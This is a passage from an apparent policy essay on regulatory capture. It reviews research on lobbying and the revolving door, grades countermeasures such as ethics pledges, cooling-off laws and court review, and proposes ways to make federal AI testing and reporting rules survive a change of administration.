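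*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. Lobbyists who once worked in Congress often say that clients pay for their knowledge of policy, not for their friends. But a senator's departure takes away a contact without changing what the lobbyist knows about policy, so the drop suggests that clients were paying at least partly for the contact.

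In a separate article, *The Power of K Street*, the same economists put the loss at about $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist, based on an earlier estimate. They also describe research by Eggers, which found that lobbyists with Democratic connections collected a larger share of all lobbying revenue when Democrats held Congress and the White House. Clients evidently shift their spending toward lobbyists with connections to the party in power.

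The sudden drop is strong evidence that clients pay for connections, but weaker evidence that connections change laws. Clients may be paying for early news of what Congress will do, or they may overestimate their lobbyists.

In *All the President's Friends*, Brown and Huang estimated what access was worth to companies. They used White House visitor logs to identify 2,401 meetings between federal officials and top executives of large and medium-sized listed companies from 2009 through 2015. From the day before a meeting to ten days after it, the company's shares rose about 0.38% more than expected, or about $380 million for a company worth $100 billion. The gain was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's and 0.27% for the others.

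Executives may visit the White House when their companies are already doing well, which makes it hard to tell whether access helps. The 2016 election provides a better test, because few investors expected Donald Trump to win and no company chose the date. In the three days after the result, companies with access to the Obama White House did about 0.70% worse than similar companies without it. Brown and Huang accounted for donations, lobbying and government contracts, but companies close to Obama may have had other reasons to fear Trump's policies, such as their views on trade or energy. Lost access may therefore not explain the whole 0.70%.

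Brown and Huang also found that companies won more government contracts after their visits, and they found some evidence that regulators treated those companies better. These findings come closer to showing an effect on policy than the share prices do, but the companies still chose when to visit. As an example of what access can do, they cite the press claim that Google's White House visits helped end its antitrust investigation. It is a poor example, because the Federal Trade Commission's staff had doubts about the case before the visits became more frequent.

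### Lawyers who leave for industry

The usual worry about the revolving door is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. An ambitious official could also be tougher on companies, since a lawyer who wins hard cases is worth more to a future employer. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tested both ideas in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, using data on 336 SEC lawyers and the 284 civil cases about misleading financial accounts that they handled between 1990 and 2007.

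About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. In cases with damages, the lawyers who later joined law firms had won larger amounts. They did not differ from their colleagues on the other two measures.

SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialize in defending clients against the agency were the toughest. A lawyer who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialization had collected 28% more in damages than one who joined a firm of middling specialization. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also about 7% more likely. This is the opposite of what simple capture predicts. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were no more lenient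 than the others.

Some measures, however, showed weaker enforcement by lawyers based in Washington and by those who joined firms with many former SEC employees. *Revolving Regulators*, by the watchdog group POGO, points to cases in which the SEC's inspector general thought the revolving door had helped hold off enforcement, including one involving the Stanford Ponzi scheme. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on departing staff inconclusive.

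The larger limitation for these cases is that deHaan and colleagues could study only lawsuits the SEC had already filed. They had no data on cases it chose not to bring, and they did not examine its leaders, who made the decision to drop its crypto lawsuits in 2025. A trial lawyer can build a reputation by winning a case, but a chairman doesn't demonstrate the same skill by ending one. I would therefore not use this study as evidence for or against Brian Brooks or David Sacks.

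Researchers know even less about dropped enforcement. Brattle's *Evidence of SEC Enforcement Activity Around SEC Leadership Changes* (2025) counts the SEC's enforcement releases under four chairs between October 2011 and June 2025. Such a count can help show whether a slowdown is normal when a new chair takes over, but not why the SEC abandoned a particular case.

### Comments on rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 with the final rules. Only business comments had an important influence on the final text. Their influence grew as businesses supplied a larger share of the comments.

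*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examines a later and less public stage, when the White House budget office reviews an agency's rule. In a sample of more than 1,500 rules, lobbying was associated with changes to the text, and changes were more likely when only business groups had lobbied. They were not more likely when only public interest groups had lobbied, though The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020) notes that public interest groups lobbied alone only a handful of times. The article also explains that a change after a lobbyist's visit is somewhat easier to attribute to the lobbyist at this stage, because the president's staff has already had plenty of chances to shape the draft.

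Cause is still only somewhat easier to show. Businesses may lobby hardest against rules with real defects, and an agency that fixes a defect is doing its job. More recent work also finds less influence. Alexander Love studied 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies seem to cite these comments partly to protect themselves in court.

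### The evidence on AI

No study has yet measured how much AI companies have changed federal policy. The research so far describes how they might change it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and counted the channels of industry influence each named.

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting (influencing which problems get attention) | 15 |
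| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (control over what officials learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status (officials' deference to prestigious companies) | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that the companies would get weak regulation or none, or rules that favored some goals over others. The counts of their concerns date from 2024, before the AI super PACs. They are useful for deciding where to look, but they don't measure how strong each channel is.

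*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests one of these worries, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed duplicates and very short comments, then used AI models to find the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

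Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group of commenters except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, advocacy groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to the groups that represent them.

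Many organizations in every sector cite their own work, but 38 commenters produced 55% of these self-citations. Thirteen of them were advocacy groups and ten were businesses. A regulator who relied on citations alone could therefore get a narrow view of the evidence from either side.

Tran and colleagues conclude that if AI companies captured regulators through information, they probably would not do it through public comments alone. That seems right, but it is only modestly reassuring. The study could not measure whether regulators acted on any of the comments, and regulators may listen to a famous company even if its comments cite no sources. The companies also have private channels, such as their talks with officials about the 2026 testing framework.

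*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, maps a much wider set of methods. They include lobbying, retaliation against critics, jobs for former policymakers and political donations, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Such a map is good evidence that companies try to influence rules, but it can't show which efforts worked, and AI companies have had many successes and many failures.

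### What would count as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too easily. If a father and son quarrel days before the father is murdered, they write, the police should look at the son, but the quarrel would not convict him. They ask for three things before anyone calls a policy captured:

1. An account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong.
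2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

They also separate weak capture, in which regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without it or with a completely new system. They call it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens rules instead of acquiring rules that keep rivals out. If the cases here are capture at all, most are corrosive. One of their examples is the Comptroller of the Currency's decision to shield national banks from state mortgage laws before the 2008 financial crisis. The same agency later tried to help fintech lenders avoid state interest caps.

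Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when voters have approved it through elections. This weakens the case against the broadband carriers, because Republicans had openly opposed net neutrality for years. It also weakens the case that repealing Biden's AI order was capture, because Trump had promised the repeal. The argument applies less to Congress's work on crypto, because the industry's ads rarely told voters what they were being asked to support.

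The three sudden reversals show how influence can fall short of capture. The fintech executives almost certainly helped save the open banking rule for a while, but free access to one's own bank data may well be good for the public. Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* points out that an industry can want something that is also in the public interest. Sacks's call delayed the AI order by only 12 days, but capture, for Carpenter and Moss, requires a consistent or repeated change of direction. The Winklevoss request replaced one sympathetic nominee with another.

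New York's RAISE Act is a stronger candidate for capture. Governor Hochul weakened it after technology companies lobbied against it, but someone would still have to show that the bill's original ban on releasing dangerous models would have prevented enough harm to justify its costs. Even then, this would be weak capture at most, because the law keeps some useful duties.

The SEC's dismissal of the Coinbase case probably comes closest to meeting the standard, because the agency permanently gave up a viable case after the company had spent heavily on the election. But Trump had publicly promised the change in policy, and the commissioners who carried it out had long favored it. There is also no agreed way to tell whether customers are worse off without the lawsuit. One could test this by predicting, for example, that they will lose more money to fraud and failed exchanges than registration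 would have cost them, and later comparing the two amounts.

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* objects that this standard is exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss say the former Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes, comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find capture hard to prove. They accept that such a strict standard may miss some real capture.

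Their caution suits scholars who want to explain how regulation fails, but it is less useful to a legislator or an inspector general because the standard is hardest to meet where officials keep the fewest records. A company that makes its request by telephone will nearly always be cleared. For practical purposes, it is enough to ask whether a company got private access, whether officials then changed a decision in its favor, and whether they can give a reason for the change that holds up without the company's help.

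## Which countermeasures have worked

In this section, a countermeasure worked if it kept a rule, a legal case or an official's independence intact when one president handed over to the next. This narrow test doesn't measure whether a surviving rule was good, and it leaves out measures that only prevent abuses in the middle of a term.

In the table, "held" means that a measure worked when someone had a reason to defeat it, and "partly held" means that it protected only some of what it covers. "Untested" means that the measure has not yet been through a change of administration or that Congress has not adopted it.

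| Measure | Grade | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics pledges | Failed | Trump revoked his own in 2021 and Biden's in 2025 |
| Cooling-off laws | Partly held | They outlast presidents but restrict contacts, not jobs |
| 130-day limit | Partly held | It may have ended one job, but nobody outside could check the count |
| Transition ethics plans and donor disclosure | Failed | The 2024 transition was late and declined some terms |
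| Senate confirmation | Failed | Agencies made major reversals before a confirmed leader arrived |
| Court review of repeals | Partly held | Agencies lost about three-quarters of first-term cases, but many quick reversals never reach a judge |
| Protection of commissioners from firing | Failed | The Supreme Court ended it for the FTC in 2026 |
| Finishing rules early | Held, against Congress only | All 81 rules cleared in April 2024 escaped the CRA |
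| CRA repeal of a rule that favors industry | Held | The true lender rule has not come back |
| Federal statutes | Partly held | The consumer finance bureau still exists but does much less |
| State laws | Held so far | Congress has not overridden any state AI law |
| Rival donors | Untested | No rule has clearly survived because of them |
| Public attention | Partly held | It has swayed legislators more than agencies |
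| Outside approval of ethics waivers | Untested | Congress has not required it |

### Ethics pledges

An ethics pledge is a set of promises that a president's appointees sign when they take a job. It adds to the restrictions in the criminal law on conflicts of interest, but it depends on an executive order, so a president can cancel it in a day.

President Obama's 2009 ethics pledge barred appointees from working on matters involving their former employers for two years, but his administration waived it within days for William Lynn, a former Raytheon lobbyist who became deputy defense secretary. Andrew McLaughlin received a reprimand for breaking the pledge by emailing former colleagues at Google.

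In January 2017, President Trump replaced Obama's ethics pledge with his own in the White House order *Ethics Commitments by Executive Branch Appointees* (2017). It barred former lobbyists for two years from working on matters they had lobbied on, and barred former appointees for five years from lobbying the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*. The office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, an opponent of Trump, later credited the order with "unique strengths", including a permanent ban on working as a foreign agent.

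President Biden's pledge, which *President Biden Issues Ethics Executive Order for Appointees* (2021) summarizes, also limited "shadow lobbying", in which former officials help lobbyists behind the scenes. It was the first pledge to ban "golden parachutes", payments from a former employer for taking a government job.

Most of the exit rules in these pledges would not have protected a later administration. Biden's appointees promised not to lobby his administration while it lasted, and those who left near the end promised not to lobby the White House for at least two years, according to CJME, a Canadian news site. Trump's five-year ban was the main promise that would have lasted well into the next presidency, but he canceled it hours before leaving office. His order freed current and former employees from the pledge at noon on January 20, 2021 (White House, 2021). President Clinton had done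 much the same in his final weeks.

The ban could have affected Ajit Pai, the former FCC chairman. It would have lasted five years, from January 2021 to January 2026, and by November 2025 he was president of the wireless carriers' trade association.

Trump rescinded Biden's ethics pledge on his first day back in office in 2025 and did not issue a new one, according to Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm*. Appointees still had to obey the ordinary ethics laws. But a new pledge in the usual form would probably not have covered David Sacks, the most influential technology adviser of the term, because he worked part-time. Biden's pledge, like the earlier ones, covered full-time political appointees, according to the law firm Skadden (2021).

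### Cooling-off laws and the 130-day limit

Cooling-off laws last longer because they are part of the criminal code, so no president can revoke them. Former officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific case or contract they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials also may not contact their old agency on someone else's behalf for a year after leaving, and the most senior must wait two years.

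Cooling-off laws have large gaps, though. They restrict contacts with the government but let a former official take almost any job and give advice in private. Brian Brooks, for example, left the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in January 2021 and was running a crypto exchange by May. A cooling-off law also might not have stopped Sacks's call about the AI order, because it covers contacts made on someone else's behalf and he was still co-chairing a presidential advisory council.

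A longer ban on taking industry jobs would close some of these gaps, but it would make hiring harder. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them work for the companies that build these models. An engineer who could not return to that work for five years after leaving government might never join. In the study of SEC lawyers by deHaan, Koh and colleagues, those who later joined specialist defense firms had been among the toughest enforcers, which is another reason for caution.

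The 130-day limit on special government employees is also in a statute, but the government has enforced it loosely. In *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lawmakers calculated that Sacks would have reached the limit on May 29, 2025, if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration. He gave up the post in March 2026, saying his time had run out, so the limit may have had some effect, but it did not end his access to the president.

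Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury have proposed a stricter law, the SEER Act. It would have required the Office of Government Ethics to agree to Sacks's waivers, made his financial disclosure public, and barred him from more decisions affecting his investments. The first requirement would probably matter most, because the White House can currently approve a waiver for its own adviser after only consulting the office.

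### The transition and the Senate

The Presidential Transition Act requires candidates to prepare an ethics plan for their transition teams. A team that accepts federal offices and money must also limit each private donation to $5,000 and publicly disclose its donors.

Trump's 2024 team turned down the federal offices and money, so the donation cap and the disclosure rule did not apply to it. According to Campaign Legal Center, the transition produced its ethics agreement months after the legal deadline, and Trump refused to sign a pledge to avoid conflicts of interest. The team still gained access to the agencies after signing an agreement with the White House in late November. The law did little to deter the team from turning down federal support, because a team with wealthy supporters doesn't need the money. It probably works better on candidates who do need the money, but to control the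 influence of rich donors it would have to work on those who don't.

Senate confirmation often comes too late, after a new administration has already acted. Brooks issued his crypto letters without ever getting a Senate confirmation vote. The SEC dropped the Coinbase case before the Senate confirmed Paul Atkins, and Russell Vought nearly shut down the consumer finance bureau as its acting head.

The Senate confirmation process can also help an industry that wants an agency to do nothing, as when Gigi Sohn's stalled nomination left the FCC deadlocked on net neutrality. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the current freeze on mass layoffs lasts only until the Senate confirms a director.

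### How repeals fared in court

Bethany Davis Noll, then litigation director of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, tracked lawsuits over the first Trump administration's rules, guidance and similar actions. *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) reports that the administration won 65 of 278 cases, or 23%. In cases about deregulation alone, it won 13 of 79, or 16%. Earlier studies had found that agencies win about 70% of the time.

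Agencies most often lost in court because they lacked authority for what they did or violated the statute they were applying. They also lost for skipping the public comment period, or for repealing a rule without addressing the benefits the repeal would give up. The administration did better before judges appointed by Republicans, but still much worse than the historical norm. By March 2021 agencies had appealed 38% of their losses and won 12% of those appeals, with nearly half still pending.

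Davis Noll's counting method affects the result slightly. Unlike earlier studies, she recorded a loss when an agency withdrew an action after someone sued. Removing those cases raises the win rate to 26%. The Institute for Policy Integrity's public tracker, *Roundup*, combines lawsuits over the same action into one entry. After adjusting for later reversals, it lists 57 wins and 188 losses, again a 23% win rate.

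The institute had filed briefs in several of the cases, so it was not a neutral observer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept a much more flattering list of its own record. In Bloomberg Law's *EPA Touts Winning Record, but Some Attorneys Dispute Its Numbers*, Davis Noll said she had omitted nearly two dozen of the EPA's cases because they were duplicates, unfinished, unrelated to Trump-era policy, or decided on procedural grounds. In one of the omitted cases, judges left a new permitting policy in place because they found they could not review it, so a company that wanted the policy still got it without a ruling on whether it was lawful.

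Brookings, a think tank, examined a selection of the most significant rules and also found that the deregulation had fared "quite poorly in court". Still, the comparison with the old 70% rate probably exaggerates how unusual the administration was, because agencies under Biden also did worse than that and most major rules never face a lawsuit.

For technology companies, the exclusions matter more than the percentage. Davis Noll left out independent agencies, executive orders that took effect on their own, repeals under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), and non-enforcement decisions that courts can't review. The count would therefore exclude the decisions that ended net neutrality, the broadband privacy rules, the Coinbase lawsuit and Biden's AI reporting order. A court did review the net neutrality repeal, and upheld it. The 23% figure shows that judges can stop careless repeals of ordinary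 rules, but technology companies have often benefited from other kinds of decisions.

### The second term so far

No comparable count of agency rules exists yet for the second Trump administration. *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026) reviewed more than 400 lawsuits of every kind and found that the administration lost nearly twice as often as it won, but did better when it appealed. Trump appointees now hold 28% of federal judgeships, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump 2.0 Environmental Case Scorecard*, so the first-term record may not repeat.

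There were also fewer large repeals to review than the White House's count suggests. The White House reported 646 deregulatory actions through October 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) found that only a handful of major rules had been eliminated by March 2026. Regulatory experts on the left and right told Government Executive (2026) that the administration had overstated its success, but that its changes to the rulemaking process could make later repeals easier.

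One change is to skip public comment more often. The law exempts rules involving foreign affairs from public comment, an exception agencies had usually read narrowly. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook*, the State Department announced that it reads the exception to cover the movement of "goods, services, data, technology, and other items" across US borders. That could include rules on AI exports. Even so, agencies mostly followed the usual procedure for their biggest repeals in the first year. Of 11 agencies that Trump told to put expiration dates on their energy rules, only two had issued rules in response, and both left most of their regulations alone.

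Several decisions from 2026 show that courts can still protect a rule or block a new one:

- In June the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld Biden's limit on fine soot, even though Trump's EPA had asked it to strike the limit down. Legal Planet's *A Trump Rollback Hits a Roadblock* (2026) notes that the opinion came from Judge Ginsburg, a libertarian who is no friend of environmental regulation. Unless the Supreme Court steps in, the EPA now has to reanalyze the scientific evidence before it can weaken the limit.
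- Two judges struck down limits on which public workers can have their student loans forgiven, because the Education Department had exceeded its authority (Law360's *Trump Public Loan Forgiveness Rule Is Unlawful, Judges Find*).
- In November a judge appointed by George W. Bush struck down a rule that sharply shortened visas for foreign students, researchers and journalists, according to Raw Story's *Judge thrashes DHS' 'arbitrary and capricious' gambit* (2026).

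The soot case fits the test best because a rule survived after the new administration turned against it. The same appeals court had upheld efficiency standards for gas furnaces and water heaters, but on June 8 the Supreme Court set that decision aside and ordered the court to reconsider (Farah 2026, *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs*). According to Law360's *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules*, it did so because the administration intends to revise the standards. A new administration's plans can therefore undo a court victory for an old rule, at least temporarily.

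The courts may also lose their most powerful remedy, the ability to cancel an unlawful rule for everyone. In October the administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may do this, according to Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* calls the case a potentially major test of judges' power to check agencies. If the administration wins, a successful lawsuit might help only the people who brought it.

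### What Loper Bright and Trump v. Slaughter changed

*Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of the law, makes both new rules and repeals harder to defend. According to an article republished by Saving Seafood (2025), a fishing industry news site, the Trump administration must now convince courts that its reading of an environmental law is the best one, not merely a reasonable one.

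*Loper Bright* also makes some victories last much longer. If an agency repeals a rule by arguing that the statute never allowed it, and a court agrees, a later administration can't bring the rule back by reading the statute differently. Broadband carriers won this kind of victory over net neutrality in 2025. Just Security describes agencies using the same approach against other rules, sometimes while ignoring the decision's statement that older rulings remain good law.

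A court can also confirm that an agency had the authority to issue a rule. That protects the rule less completely, because the next administration may still repeal it for policy reasons if the statute leaves the agency a choice. An industry that wants no rule therefore gains more from winning in court than the rule's supporters do. For a rule to be fully protected, Congress has to require it.

*Trump v. Slaughter* removed a different protection by overruling the 1935 precedent that had kept presidents from firing Federal Trade Commission members over policy. Trump had already dismissed dozens of officials with similar protection since January 2025, so much of their agencies' independence had in practice ended before the ruling. The Court's reasoning applies to agencies that write binding rules, judge cases or sue private parties, as most commissions do.

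According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress still has some ways to slow a president down. It could require a quorum, a minimum number of members, before a commission may act. Such a rule would have stopped the Commodity Futures Trading Commission from making decisions when it was down to a single member. Congress could also require more than a simple majority, so that the majority on a commission split three to two by party would need at least one vote from the other party. Both rules would make it harder for a new majority to repeal protections, but also harder for any majority to adopt them. With a quorum rule, an industry could sometimes stop a commission from acting by helping to keep seats empty.

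Taking power away from the commissions would be even harder. Justice Gorsuch expects a president to veto such a law, so Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

### Finishing early and writing laws

*New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) describes how the Biden White House hurried to finish rules before the CRA's lookback period began. It finished reviewing 81 rules in April 2024, compared with 24 in April 2020 and 17 in April 2016. It then worked with agencies to get the rules published and delivered to Congress. The last arrived on August 2, two weeks before the cutoff. In 2016 and 2020, some rules reviewed in April did not reach Congress until late August or September.

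Revesz ran that effort, but critics of Biden's policies also concede that it worked. Issuing rules early also let the administration that wrote them begin defending them in court. New administrations commonly ask judges to pause lawsuits against a rule while they plan its repeal, which prevents a ruling in the rule's favor.

The rules on broadband privacy, large payment apps and tax reporting by decentralized exchanges were finished too late, and Congress canceled them. Finishing a rule early protects it from Congress, but not from weak enforcement. The consumer bureau's limit on payday lenders' withdrawals was years old when the bureau said enforcing it would not be a priority.

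The CRA has also protected the public from a late favor to industry, the true lender rule, which even a sympathetic comptroller can't reissue.

Statutes have held up much better than agencies' willingness to apply them. The consumer bureau survived because only Congress can abolish it, but it stopped doing most of its work. A statute that creates an agency doesn't help much unless it also requires the agency to do specific tasks that someone can ask a court to enforce.

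Statutes can also lock in mistakes. Regulators fought for two decades over which of two legal categories applied to broadband, and Congress has not revised those categories since 1996. A law that defined dangerous AI models by a fixed amount of computing power could become outdated much faster. If an industry writes its own preferences into the law, as stablecoin issuers partly did, the public may be stuck with them.

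### States, rival money and public attention

California's net neutrality law outlasted both the federal repeal and the Justice Department's lawsuit, though a condition on broadband grants now threatens its enforcement. The AI safety laws of California and New York have survived every attempt at federal preemption so far, but they have not yet faced a change of president. Lobbyists also weakened earlier versions before the governors signed the laws, so their survival does not show that they are strong.

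Rival donors have helped less than they appear to. Public First, the AI network that favors stronger safeguards, outspent its opponents in Alex Bores's primary, but Bores lost. The network did not yet exist when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to keep state AI laws, so it played no part in that result. Its spending may reassure legislators who want to regulate AI, but that benefit would be hard to observe.

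Money from rival donors also gives them influence over which safeguards get attention. Some of the support for Bores came from an investor in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. If safety rules began to hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, its backers might no longer want to fund campaigns for those rules.

Public attention has done more, but mainly when elected officials had to vote. Objections from governors and attorneys general of both parties helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, and activists in California got a legislator to restore most of the net neutrality bill he had weakened. Agencies have been much harder to influence. The FCC repealed net neutrality after receiving millions of genuine comments along with the fake ones, and news reports about Google's meetings came two years after the FTC had closed its case. Attention may also fade, or lead legislators to focus on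 dramatic cases over common ones.

### What AI testing and reporting rules would need

Federal testing of frontier models depends on voluntary agreements, an executive order and an office without a statute of its own. The next president could end all of it in January 2029. The table lists what each countermeasure would require.

| Measure | What it would require for AI |
| --- | --- |
| Federal statute | A permanent testing office, a duty to report, and power to update which models count |
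| Early rule | A final rule by about April 2028 |
| Court review | Public reasons for the rule, and someone with a right to sue if the office stops its work |
| Limits on a president's control | A vote of more than one party's members, or published reasons, before officials weaken the tests |
| Ethics pledges and waivers | Coverage of part-time advisers, and outside approval of their waivers |
| Cooling-off period | A ban on lobbying the testing office, but not on working in AI |
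| 130-day limit | A public count of days worked |
| Transition rules | Disclosure of donors and AI investments before a team sees companies' test results |
| Senate confirmation | A confirmed director, and limits on what an acting one can cancel |
| State laws | A federal minimum that states may exceed |
| Rival donors | Disclosed donors without a stake in a developer |
| Public attention | Prompt publication of serious incidents and of refusals to take part in testing |

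Congress would have to pass the statute first, since an agency needs clear authority after *Loper Bright*. The Defense Production Act was a doubtful basis for Biden's reporting requirement even before that decision. A new law should name the reports that developers must file and require the testing office to collect them. If the law only allowed the office to request the reports, its next director could choose not to.

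If Congress keeps a calendar like that of 2024, the next lookback period will begin around August 2028. Binding rules usually take one to three years, so a law passed in mid-2027 would leave less than a year to finish one by April 2028. The Biden administration proposed its reporting rule too late, in September 2024, after the lookback period had begun. If the Commerce Department had finished that rule, Congress could have canceled it and barred a similar one, so it may have been better left unfinished.

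Court review would need some adjustments. The government has good reasons to keep its cyberattack tests secret, but it could publish the procedure and let judges see the classified parts. The Supreme Court's decision on universal remedies, if it takes the case, could also matter a great deal, because restoring a canceled reporting duty only for the people who sued would achieve almost nothing. The plaintiffs would probably be states or advocacy groups, not the companies with something to report.

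If Congress insists on overriding state laws, it could make the override end automatically when the federal reporting duty ends. A president who stopped federal reporting would then bring the state laws back into force. That would give developers who want a single national rule a reason to defend it after an election.
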